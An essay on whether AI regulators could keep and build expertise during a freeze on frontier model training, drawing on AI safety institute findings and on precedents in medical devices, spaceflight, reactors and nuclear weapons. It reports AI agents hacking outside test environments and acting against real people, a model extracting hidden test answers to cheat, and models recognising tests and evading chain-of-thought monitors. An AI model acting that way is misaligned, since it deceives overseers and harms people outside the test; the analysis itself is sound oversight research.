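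The test itself had two weaknesses. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation as it ran, and it had given the agents internet access because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Staff could have reviewed that decision without a new model, and the earlier alert gave them a reason to. Critics of a freeze can point out that only a new model revealed how serious the problem was, while supporters can reply that models were changing faster than the testers could reconsider their precautions.

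CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* noted that a private security tester disclosed similar behaviour at about the same time. The largest such case was OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face. METR's brief independent report on the breach, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, whereas The Decoder had described the attack in July as an attempt to get the solution to a benchmark.

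That correction affects what a regulator should do next. Better security may help if agents are after an answer key, but if they are trying to work out the scoring, testers also need to examine what the scoring rewards. METR and Redwood Research, which published a report the same day, are private organisations, but public officials with the same logs could do this kind of study during a freeze.

### The findings sorted by source

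The table's hypothetical freeze begins six months before each finding was published, and under it other developers may catch up with the best models of that date.

| Source | Finding | Published by | Possible during the freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model before public release | Mythos Preview finishes a 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | AISI, April 2026 | No |
| New model before public release | A newer version finishes it in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network in 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 | No |
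| New model before public release | GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models | AISI, September 2026 | No, though staff could have designed the test |
| Models mostly in use already | Five models break the rules of hacking tests in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs | AISI, July 2026, as reported by The Decoder | Probably, with older models |
| Models mostly in use already | An agent in a closed environment works out which organisation is testing it | AISI, April 2026 | Probably |
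| Models mostly in use already | Raising the limit on computing during a test changes the measured ability | AISI, summer 2026 | Yes |
| Models mostly in use already | An automated method gets past the strongest safeguards | AISI, February 2026 | Yes |
| Open-weight model | DeepSeek's most secure model complies with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common attack | NIST, September 2025 | Probably, with an earlier version |
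| Open-weight model | DeepSeek V4 is about eight months behind, not two | CAISI, May 2026 | Yes, though the gap would be closing |
| Open-weight model | The best open models trail by 4 to 7 months at hacking | AISI, July 2026 | Partly |
| Open-weight model | Kimi K3 finishes the network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | CAISI, July 2026 | Probably not |
| Open-weight model | Filtering the training data of protein models works, but further training may undo it | AISI, October 2026 | Yes |
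| Incident | Agents act against real people in 10 of 122 runs | AISI, August 2026 | Probably not |
| Incident | The same test had open internet access and no live monitoring designed for it | AISI, August 2026 | Yes |

Officials could have made nine of these 14 findings, at least in part, during a freeze, so regulators can learn from existing systems as well as new ones. But the other five include the most urgent warnings, and further study of older models could not have produced the same results.

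Those five would also have mattered less during a freeze. A bank does not need to know that Mythos Preview can take over a weakly defended network if nobody has trained the model. Not having the five would become a problem when training resumed.

The findings also differ in what staff gained from making them, so a count of findings is a poor measure of expertise. In checking DeepSeek's claims, CAISI practised choosing tests, running a model on its own machines and explaining a disagreement with a developer. AISI learned something very important about Mythos Preview when the model finished The Last Ones, but AISI's staff were repeating a test they already knew how to run.

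### What public bodies did during the halts of 2026

Several halts in 2026 resembled parts of a freeze. None was a full one, since other companies went on developing models throughout.

The summer suspension of Claude Fable 5 affected the use of that model, not the training of new ones. AISI's posts from June and early July cover other work, including a benchmark of whether chatbots admit to being AI, the release of its engineering methods and a joint statement with Germany. By late July it was testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced with Fable 5, so it had at least one of that generation's strongest models to study within weeks.

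OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered evaluation as well as training. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra just after that announcement, on 28 September. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

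AISI had tested Astra before its release, so this result shows what early access can achieve but is little evidence about access during the later pause. It also shows that officials can turn an incident into a test quite quickly. The simulated attacks resembled what Mythos 5 had done on the real internet in July, and two months later AISI had comparable figures for two OpenAI models without putting any real person at risk.

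Anthropic's models reached outside systems during security evaluations, which the company blamed on a mistake in how a third party had set up the test environment. The US radio station WDEZ reported that Anthropic then paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly halted its own. For an official, this is worse than a freeze on training, because the company can go on building models while outsiders lose their chance to examine them.

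METR again did the closest study of what had gone wrong, a kind of investigation that doesn't require a new model. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and both sides could extend it.

AISI also halted its own highest-risk hacking evaluations after the July incident, and resumed most of them around 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of its teams used this time, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, to tighten controls on internet access, add live monitoring of tests, and change how they design tests and make decisions about risk.

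These two months are the clearest example of a public body learning while it held back from part of its live work. Its staff learned mostly about their own methods, as supporters of a freeze would predict. In the same period AISI released a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and on 23 October it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. But a new model had prompted the work, and AISI meanwhile went on testing other new models. The episode doesn't show whether staff would have been as productive after a year without new models.

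AISI still did not think it had caught up when it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The paper says that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. Better tests of finished models would not be enough to deal with those risks.

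The institute also lost some of its access that autumn, although there was no freeze. In early September, Anthropic decided not to share Mythos 5.1 with AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, according to Politico, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

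For those weeks AISI had some of the drawbacks of a freeze and few of its benefits, because it could not study certain new models but their developers kept working.

The European AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill. Its staff could keep learning how companies answer its requests for information and what they leave out.

### Why the record favours new models

The table cannot show how much officials learn from each kind of model, because the institutes did not choose their models at random. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* directed the new body to focus on "the most advanced current AI capabilities" and on future developments. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that the institute concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or beat the best available. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading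 models and adds open ones only where relevant. CAISI tests Chinese models partly because the US government's AI Action Plan directs it to.

Differences in testing time can distort a count of findings. Suppose a hypothetical institute spends 900 hours on new models and makes 18 findings, and spends 100 hours on old models and makes 4. New models account for more than 80 percent of the findings, but old models yielded 4 findings per 100 hours, twice the rate of new ones. Neither AISI nor CAISI publishes its results alongside the hours spent on each model, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

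The rate of new findings would probably not stay the same either. The first 100 hours with an old model may turn up the easy findings, and the next 1,000 may add very little, as Bostrom's argument about safety work would suggest. The auditors in the sandbagging game, however, still had things to try when their time ran out. Both could be true, because a freeze might last far longer than the game did.

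Publication adds another bias. A report that a model can do something for the first time attracts far more attention than a report that testers spent a month on last year's model and found nothing. This makes new models look more informative than they are. Institutes may also have to keep some results about unreleased models confidential, which would have the opposite effect. The published posts don't show which effect is larger.

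An institute could run a modest trial to find out whether testers learn more from new models or old ones. For three months, it would randomly assign half of its testing teams to the newest model and half to one that is a year old, with equal hours and computing budgets. Each team would log every new kind of failure it found, and other testers would try to reproduce it. At the end, all the teams would do the same blind audit of unfamiliar models with planted flaws. The institute would use the logs to compare findings per hour on the two models, and the audit results to compare how skilled the two groups of testers had become.

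The cost of running the models should not be an obstacle. At the prices AISI gives, ten full attempts at The Last Ones cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The greater burden would be taking half of the testers off the newest models for three months.

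## How other fields learned with and without live projects

The record of public AI testing is too short to show what officials would learn over several years without any new models. Four other technical fields have longer histories, and people in them learned under very different conditions. American reviewers of medical devices had a steady supply of new products. The US spaceflight regulator could watch new vehicles fly but could not write most rules for the safety of the people inside. Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States went decades with few new reactors to license, and American nuclear weapons designers had to stop test explosions, their most important experiment.

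### First devices and later ones

A company that wants to sell a high-risk medical device in the United States, such as a heart valve, needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If reviewers learn from live cases, the first device of its kind should take longer to approve than later ones. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that first devices took 7.2 months (34 percent) longer, which implies about 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one.

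Stern also found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, even though the gap looks like the effect of practice. If reviewers had been slow because they were learning how an unfamiliar device worked, novelty should have mattered more. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of defibrillators, which waited longer when the FDA put them under a new product code, even though its staff had handled defibrillators for years. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, Stern said many of the big delays came with new product categories, not with products that surprised the reviewers.

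A likelier cause is that nobody had settled what evidence a new kind of product needed. Drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug, first reached the FDA in 2002. The agency published formal guidance on them only in 2008, after five applications and four approvals, according to MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals*. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes Stern's 30 years of data, reports that after the FDA issued guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. The FDA chose when to issue guidance and may have done so when its staff already understood a device well, in which case some of the improvement would have come anyway.

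Companies learn too, and the maker of a second stent can read about the trial that won approval for the first and copy its design, which shortens the review even if the reviewers have learned nothing. Later drugs take slightly longer to review than the first of their kind, even though drug reviewers presumably also learn from practice. This is another reason not to treat the gap in review times as a measure of reviewers' skill.

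Speed is also a poor measure of judgement, since a reviewer who has become careless will approve the fifth device faster than the first. Stern's sample contains only devices that the FDA eventually approved, as she acknowledged in a discussion hosted by IGERT Video Hall (2013), so it can't show whether reviewers got better at rejecting bad ones. A better test would compare recalls and injuries for early and late devices in each category, allowing for companies learning to build them better.

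For an AI agency, the stent guidance is the most useful part of the study. Much of the difficulty of a first case seems to go away once officials write down what they expect, and a freeze would give them time to do that. But the FDA's staff had five real applications to draw on, and an AI regulator that had never ruled on a frontier model would have much less experience to use in writing its criteria.

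### Watching flights without the power to set rules

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing most rules for the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. The agency can still protect the public on the ground, set basic medical and training requirements, and make companies tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle. It can also regulate a design feature or practice that has caused, or nearly caused, a death or serious injury. Congress called the restriction a learning period. It was supposed to end in 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

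This was nearly the opposite of a freeze on AI, because the rules stayed the same while the technology developed. It is a useful test for critics of a freeze, since officials had two decades of live development to watch.

For most of that time they had few flights to observe. Companies flew people on 15 licensed or permitted missions from 2004 to 2020, then on 27 between January 2021 and June 2024. SpaceNews reports that Congress extended the period because there had been too few flights to base rules on.

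Even the busier years provide little evidence about rare accidents. As of May 2025, one of 36 suborbital flights had ended in a fatal accident, a rate of 2.8 percent, but with so few flights the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 14.5 percent. NASA expects the spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have an estimated risk of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270. A company would need about 800 flights in a row without losing a crew to demonstrate that with 95 percent confidence from flights alone, so NASA relies on engineering analysis of the design. Even without a freeze, an AI regulator can't learn the rate of rare catastrophes from releases either.

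Congress wanted to know when the FAA and the industry would be ready for rules, and in 2017 the FAA proposed a set of indicators. One group measured the FAA's own expertise by how far the agency had helped to create a safety framework, worked with industry on standards, published safety practices and gained experience of taking part in such a framework. These indicators measure activity, so an agency could do well on all four while its staff made poor judgements.

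The research organisation RAND reviewed the indicators for Congress in *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023) and found that many were too vague to measure and that none had a target. In 2019 the FAA had concluded that no part of commercial human spaceflight was ready for a new safety framework. In 2022, in an interim version of its *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities*, it declared both the industry and the department ready to develop one. Without targets, nobody could check either conclusion. RAND also could not assess companies' safety practices directly, because the companies treated them as proprietary.

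They recommended letting the ban lapse, and did not find that it had by itself helped the industry develop standards or the government prepare. But according to the Congressional Research Service, every US operator that flew people was represented on the FAA's advisory committee, and all of them considered the learning period crucial. The committee thought it could take decades for flights to become routine enough to regulate.

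FAA staff did learn some things from watching live missions. Their 2014 recommended practices, which were voluntary, assumed that an orbital craft would stay up for at most two weeks and could return to Earth within a day. They did not explicitly cover docking, spacewalks or longer missions. After several years of flights, the FAA reported that the document needed substantial updates, and it issued a new version in 2023. This is good evidence for the critics' side, because careful people wrote the first version and then learned from live missions what they had left out.

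In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one of its two pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, advised the FAA to assign inspectors to companies instead of to individual launches, so that they would get to know each company's training and procedures. It did not ask for new safety rules. Inspectors could learn a good deal this way without any new legal power, but only if companies let them see enough. AI evaluators who see a model for a few weeks before each release are in much the same position as the FAA's inspectors were before the accident.

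### Decades with few new reactors

Nuclear regulators in the US and Britain went through something like a freeze, although no law in either country stopped the building of nuclear power stations. After 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved no new reactor for construction until 2012, when it licensed two at the Vogtle site in Georgia. British regulators licensed the site of Sizewell B in 1987 and did not license another new power station until Hinkley Point C, also in 2012.

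Both agencies still had plenty to do. The NRC oversaw about 100 operating reactors, dealt with ageing parts, and ruled on requests to run plants at higher power or for longer. It also reviewed new designs on paper and certified three of them in the late 1990s. One of these, the AP600, was never built, but Westinghouse developed it into the larger AP1000, the type now at Vogtle. Reviewers who had worked on the AP600 therefore had experience they could use on a real project years later.

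Inspectors found it much harder to stay in practice at inspecting construction. An American inspector who joined in 1990 could have worked for 20 years without seeing a new project begin, and British inspectors had only Sizewell B, which was finished by 1995. It is difficult to establish how much skill the agencies lost in this time. Vogtle's years of delay are poor evidence about inspectors, because its main contractor went bankrupt and its design and suppliers also caused problems.

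The NRC's remaining experience was also narrow, since almost all of its work concerned reactors cooled by ordinary water. In December 2023 it approved construction of Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten salt. This was its first construction approval in more than 50 years for a reactor not cooled by water. The decision came about two years after the application, which suggests that people trained on one kind of reactor can learn to assess another, though it doesn't yet show that they assessed Hermes well.

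Britain paid its regulators to prepare for advanced nuclear reactor designs. In December 2017 the government offered up to £7 million to develop their capability, with up to £5 million more if the first stage went well, as The Engineer reported. In 2022 Rolls-Royce's design became the first small modular reactor to enter Britain's formal design assessment, so the regulators had more than four years to prepare.

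They had contact with developers during those years. The £5 million was meant to help regulators discuss new designs with the people involved and keep their assessment methods up to date. It came in a UK government announcement that also gave about £10 million each to three engineering projects, one of them a reactor cooled by liquid lead. Later, a UK government programme for high-temperature gas reactors offered up to £830,000 to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency. ONR (2026) now encourages companies to ask for advice before they apply for anything, through a voluntary process called Early Engagement.

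The nuclear regulator, ONR, has prepared for AI in a similar way. It won about £261,000 for a seven-month project on computer vision and data classification in nuclear installations, and planned to use a sandbox to explore how to regulate such systems (ONR, 2025).

These announcements describe funding and intentions, but none tests whether staff became better at assessing designs. The first serious test will come when companies submit designs. Under UK government plans, X-Energy and Centrica would build 12 advanced reactors at Hartlepool, and the government's *Advanced Nuclear Framework* sets up a process for such projects to submit detailed plans. X-Energy's design uses hot helium and a graphite core. British inspectors have overseen gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores for decades, including one station at Hartlepool, so they already have some relevant experience.

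An AI regulator could try to copy this early contact during a freeze by asking to see engineers' plans for their next model, which they could still draw up under a cap on training. But while an engineer can use a reactor's drawings to calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump fails, nobody can use a training plan to calculate whether the model will break out of a test environment.

### Weapons designers after the last test

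American nuclear weapons designers experienced something much closer to a true freeze. For 47 years they designed, tested and refined nuclear explosives and put them into the stockpile, and the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on testing, which became indefinite in 1995, but the designers still had to vouch for the weapons every year. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the programme that replaced testing. The programme cost several billion dollars a year and covered seven types of weapon.

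Technicians take some weapons apart each year and look for signs of ageing. If they find a cracked part or a changed material, designers add the defect to a computer simulation of the explosion. They check the simulation against measurements from old nuclear tests and against new experiments that produce no nuclear yield. Some of these experiments use chemical explosives to compress plutonium in an arrangement that can't sustain a chain reaction. Others use powerful X-ray machines to photograph the implosion of a mock weapon that contains a harmless substitute for plutonium. The heads of the laboratories then report whether the weapons still work and whether nuclear testing needs to resume.

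New designers' training in this system became longer and more formal, according to Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied them. They also used modern physics to reinterpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been lying in filing cabinets. A proposal to use a new glue in an old weapon could frighten a whole design team.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which is lost when the people who have it die unless they pass it on. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argued, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent a good part of the work.

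MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists, who were among the best in Europe, still needed four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that part of the Soviet delay came from the effort of producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war. They also interviewed American designers, who insisted that they still needed human judgement even with simulations of up to a million lines of code. The United States had at most a few dozen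 fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

The copying history concerns people trying to gain a skill they had never had, whereas a test ban raises the question of whether people can keep and teach a skill they already have. Later assessments were fairly encouraging on that question. In 2006, nearly 15 years into the moratorium, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* described the weapons programmes as "remarkably healthy", although many of the most experienced designers had left. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made the weapons riskier to certify, and thought the weapons' lives could be extended by decades. A National Academies panel concluded in 2012 that US technical ability to maintain the stockpile without tests was better than its predecessors had expected ten years earlier.

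These assessments don't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi. JASON warned that the necessary expertise was under threat from unstable programmes and a feeling that the work no longer mattered. A senior engineer at Los Alamos told the anthropologist he doubted that younger colleagues could carry out a test if asked. The assessments measure experts' confidence in the weapons, which nobody has confirmed by detonating one. Even before the moratorium, experts disagreed about how much testing that confidence needed. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that Livermore, the other design laboratory, argued for continued tests while Ray Kidder, one of its own physicists, dissented.

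The laboratories have most convincingly preserved the ability to judge whether an old design still works, while their ability to create a new one is less certain. They planned to certify a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, without a nuclear test, which would have shown how far they trusted skills built since 1992, but Congress stopped funding it before anyone built one.

### What practice could be replaced

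| Case | What stopped | What people could still practise on | How anyone checked the results | Hardest practice to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Nothing | A steady supply of applications | Approval times, which measure speed and not accuracy | The first few decisions in a new category |
| Commercial spaceflight, US | Most rules for the safety of people on board | Live flights, voluntary standards, one fatal accident | Readiness indicators without targets | Obtaining companies' safety data and enforcing rules |
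| Reactors, US and UK | Nearly all new construction, through lack of orders | Operating plants, designs on paper, early talks with developers | Formal assessments, often many years later | Inspecting construction; judging unfamiliar designs |
| Nuclear weapons, US | All nuclear tests | Existing weapons, old test data, simulations, experiments without a nuclear yield | Old data, small experiments and yearly reviews, but no full test | Testing a complete weapon; proving a new design |
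| Frontier AI during a freeze | Training of stronger models | Existing models, past incidents, exercises with known answers | Repeated tests of existing models; nothing for later ones until training resumes | Deciding on a stronger model before its release |

The weapons case is the most encouraging for supporters of a freeze, because a community of experts went without its central experiment for decades and, on the available evidence, remained competent. But the designers began with decades of test results and with veterans who had run the tests and could teach newcomers to read them. An AI agency would begin with far less, since even Britain's AI Security Institute dates only from 2023. The designers also looked after the same seven types of weapon before and after the halt, whereas an AI regulator would be preparing for models that did not exist yet.

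AI testers would have a large advantage over weapons designers because they could run existing models thousands of times and check their predictions about them. A designer can never do this with a weapon. The testers should therefore get better at testing those models faster than designers improve at their own work, and would know more about how skilled they were. But designers can use physics to predict much of how a small change affects an explosion. AI testers have no comparable theory for predicting the behavior of a much stronger model from the models they know.

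Weapons designers and reactor inspectors also did work throughout in which mistakes could have serious consequences. A designer who missed a serious fault might have left the country with a weapon that did not work, and an inspector's mistake at an operating plant could have hurt people. During a freeze, an AI agency would have that kind of responsibility only when it ruled on existing models and products, as a nuclear inspector does with an ageing plant.

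The designers could go back to the tests of the 1950s only because their predecessors had recorded them and kept the results. An AI agency would need a similar archive before a freeze began. The archive would include logs of training runs, failed evaluations and incidents, and the reasons for each release decision, but most of this material belongs to the developers.

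## Whether expertise built during a freeze would fit later systems

An AI regulator that trained its staff during a freeze would be relying on transfer, meaning that skills and methods learned on one generation of systems would still work on the next. Test questions, numerical thresholds and familiarity with one family of models will probably go out of date quickly. Legal powers, access procedures, secure facilities, and skill in statistics and judging evidence should last longer. The record since 2021 mostly supports this division.

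### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length means how long a human expert needs. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each model on every task six times, and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log t))).

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the model's horizon, the value of t at which P is one half, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate H, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, because if a model solves nearly everything, very different values of H fit its results about equally well.

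METR ran into this problem soon after renewing its tests. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On 8 May, 99 days later, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

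In June, METR (2026) gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon but considered none of them robust, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. It used intermediate submissions to get at hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

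How long a test set lasts depends on how fast models improve, which is hard to predict. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January update, put growth in the time horizon at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Suppose an agency writes a test set with tasks of up to 16 hours when the best model has a horizon of one hour. The test set would last about two and a half years at threefold growth and about 14 months at tenfold growth.

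An agency could write much harder tests during a freeze, because timing the tasks requires people rather than models. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 14,400 hours, or nine person-years, which an agency of 100 people could manage over two years. But no model could do the tasks yet, so none would expose their loopholes as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The agency would find many of the mistakes in its new tests only when training resumed.

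METR published its own replacement in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the update's title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

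A model can also score near a test's ceiling in one set-up and well below it in another. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a different one. With the second harness, the benchmark could no longer be used to tell whether a later model was better. An agency that had used only the standard harness would have thought the benchmark still had plenty of room to measure improvement.

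Harder tests may still measure the wrong thing. Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He estimates that, with 80 percent reliability, models complete real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes long at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because experts who already know a project work much faster than the contractors METR times. A regulator that set a limit in benchmark hours would still have a poor idea of how much real work the models under that limit could do.

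### Models that recognise a test

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, has been a useful way to catch deception. In 2025, METR used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR also had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning the following June.

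Chain-of-thought monitoring may now be getting less effective. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. It was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to have little value soon, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

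A test that models have learned to evade is more dangerous than one on which they all get top scores, because it keeps producing reassuring results. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving openly, since that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. METR might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It said that an evaluator could not settle the question with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

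Existing models already recognise some tests, so officials could study this problem during a freeze. They could learn which details reveal a test and build more realistic tests. But they would not know whether a stronger model was recognising those tests from details they had missed.

### Compute thresholds

Several governments have defined frontier AI by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶. Compute thresholds were attractive because training compute is hard to hide and was for years a fairly good guide to what a model could do.

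Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that thresholds on training compute were already becoming an unreliable guide to what models can do. Reasoning models get some of their ability by using more compute when they answer a question, and a limit on training doesn't count that compute. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo thought it might be running out of good data, though he noted that researchers disagreed. Even if he was wrong about that, a threshold becomes a worse guide once a large part of progress comes from sources it doesn't measure.

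The estimates by Davidson and colleagues show how large the error can be. If a post-training enhancement improved performance as much as five times the training compute would, but added only 1 percent to the compute used, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold. Its official total would rise only to about 3.03 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. Better training methods increase the error further.

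The AI Act's wording can become outdated, as can its compute threshold. Caputo points out that the Act regulates "models", although agents and other systems built around models may now be the larger source of risk. Those drafting the EU's code of practice were trying to fix this in 2025. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and must keep the criteria up to date. Staff who understood why legislators chose that threshold might be able to help with both tasks, whereas knowing only how to count FLOP would be of little use.

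### The redrafting of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, with strict duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so they did not fit easily into the draft's categories. Member states were already working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and they agreed on a version that included such rules a week later. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. Negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models that December, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

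Much of what an official learned by mastering the EU's draft AI Act in 2021 would still have applied to the final law. The risk-based approach survived, along with most of the high-risk uses and the duties attached to them. But the official would have had to learn the chapter on general-purpose models from scratch, and that chapter matters most for frontier AI.

Legislators rewrote the law because they could see the technology changing. If developers had frozen AI in April 2021, the draft would still have fit the technology, and legislators would have had no strong reason to add the missing chapter until after the freeze. But they might also have finished much sooner, because the technology was fixed, and had time to write a procedure for changing the law.

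### Methods that have carried over

METR's time horizon measure has stayed in use much longer than some of its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) applied the measure to 13 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The weakest models failed nearly all the ordinary tasks, so METR added 66 shorter ones. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR was still using the measure in November 2026, after replacing tasks at the hard end. Many other tasks stayed in use for longer. METR kept 155 of its 170 when it enlarged the set in January, though it revised 53.

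Psychologists used statistical curves of this kind to compare students and exam questions long before language models existed, and America's CAISI applied the same idea to DeepSeek V4. Testing software has also lasted. Britain's AISI released Inspect in 2024, and Starace used it two years later to run Claude Opus 4.7. Caputo expected AISI's general approach to remain useful even if progress no longer came from pretraining, but thought more frontier developers might overwhelm it.

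Some procedures for getting information have also been reused with later models. In 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to check whether its results for GPT-5 might be misleading. OpenAI answered a similar questionnaire about GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. METR had warned that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

An access procedure can stay in place while yielding less information. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted information. But to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such access still depends on company policy while legal requirements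 for audits take shape, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

China set up a registry in 2021 for certain kinds of algorithm, and according to Caputo it has since expanded to include frontier AI. He thinks this experience may have prepared Chinese regulators to keep track of many developers at once. But a registry is fairly easy to extend, because officials can record that a model exists without understanding what it can do.

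Secure facilities have contained models less well than one might expect, as AISI found when Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during a test. The buildings, machines and some of the habits would still be useful after a freeze, but staff would need to assume that the next model could get past barriers that contained the last one.

There is very little direct evidence on whether judgement would carry over to later systems. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is encouraging, because its staff could still assess the model after their main measurement had failed. They used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. But the trend would be a much poorer guide after a freeze.

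| Part of expertise | Evidence that it ages | Evidence that it lasts | Work needed when training resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | METR's hardest tasks were too easy within 99 days | Most of the older tasks remained in use | Check the new tasks for loopholes |
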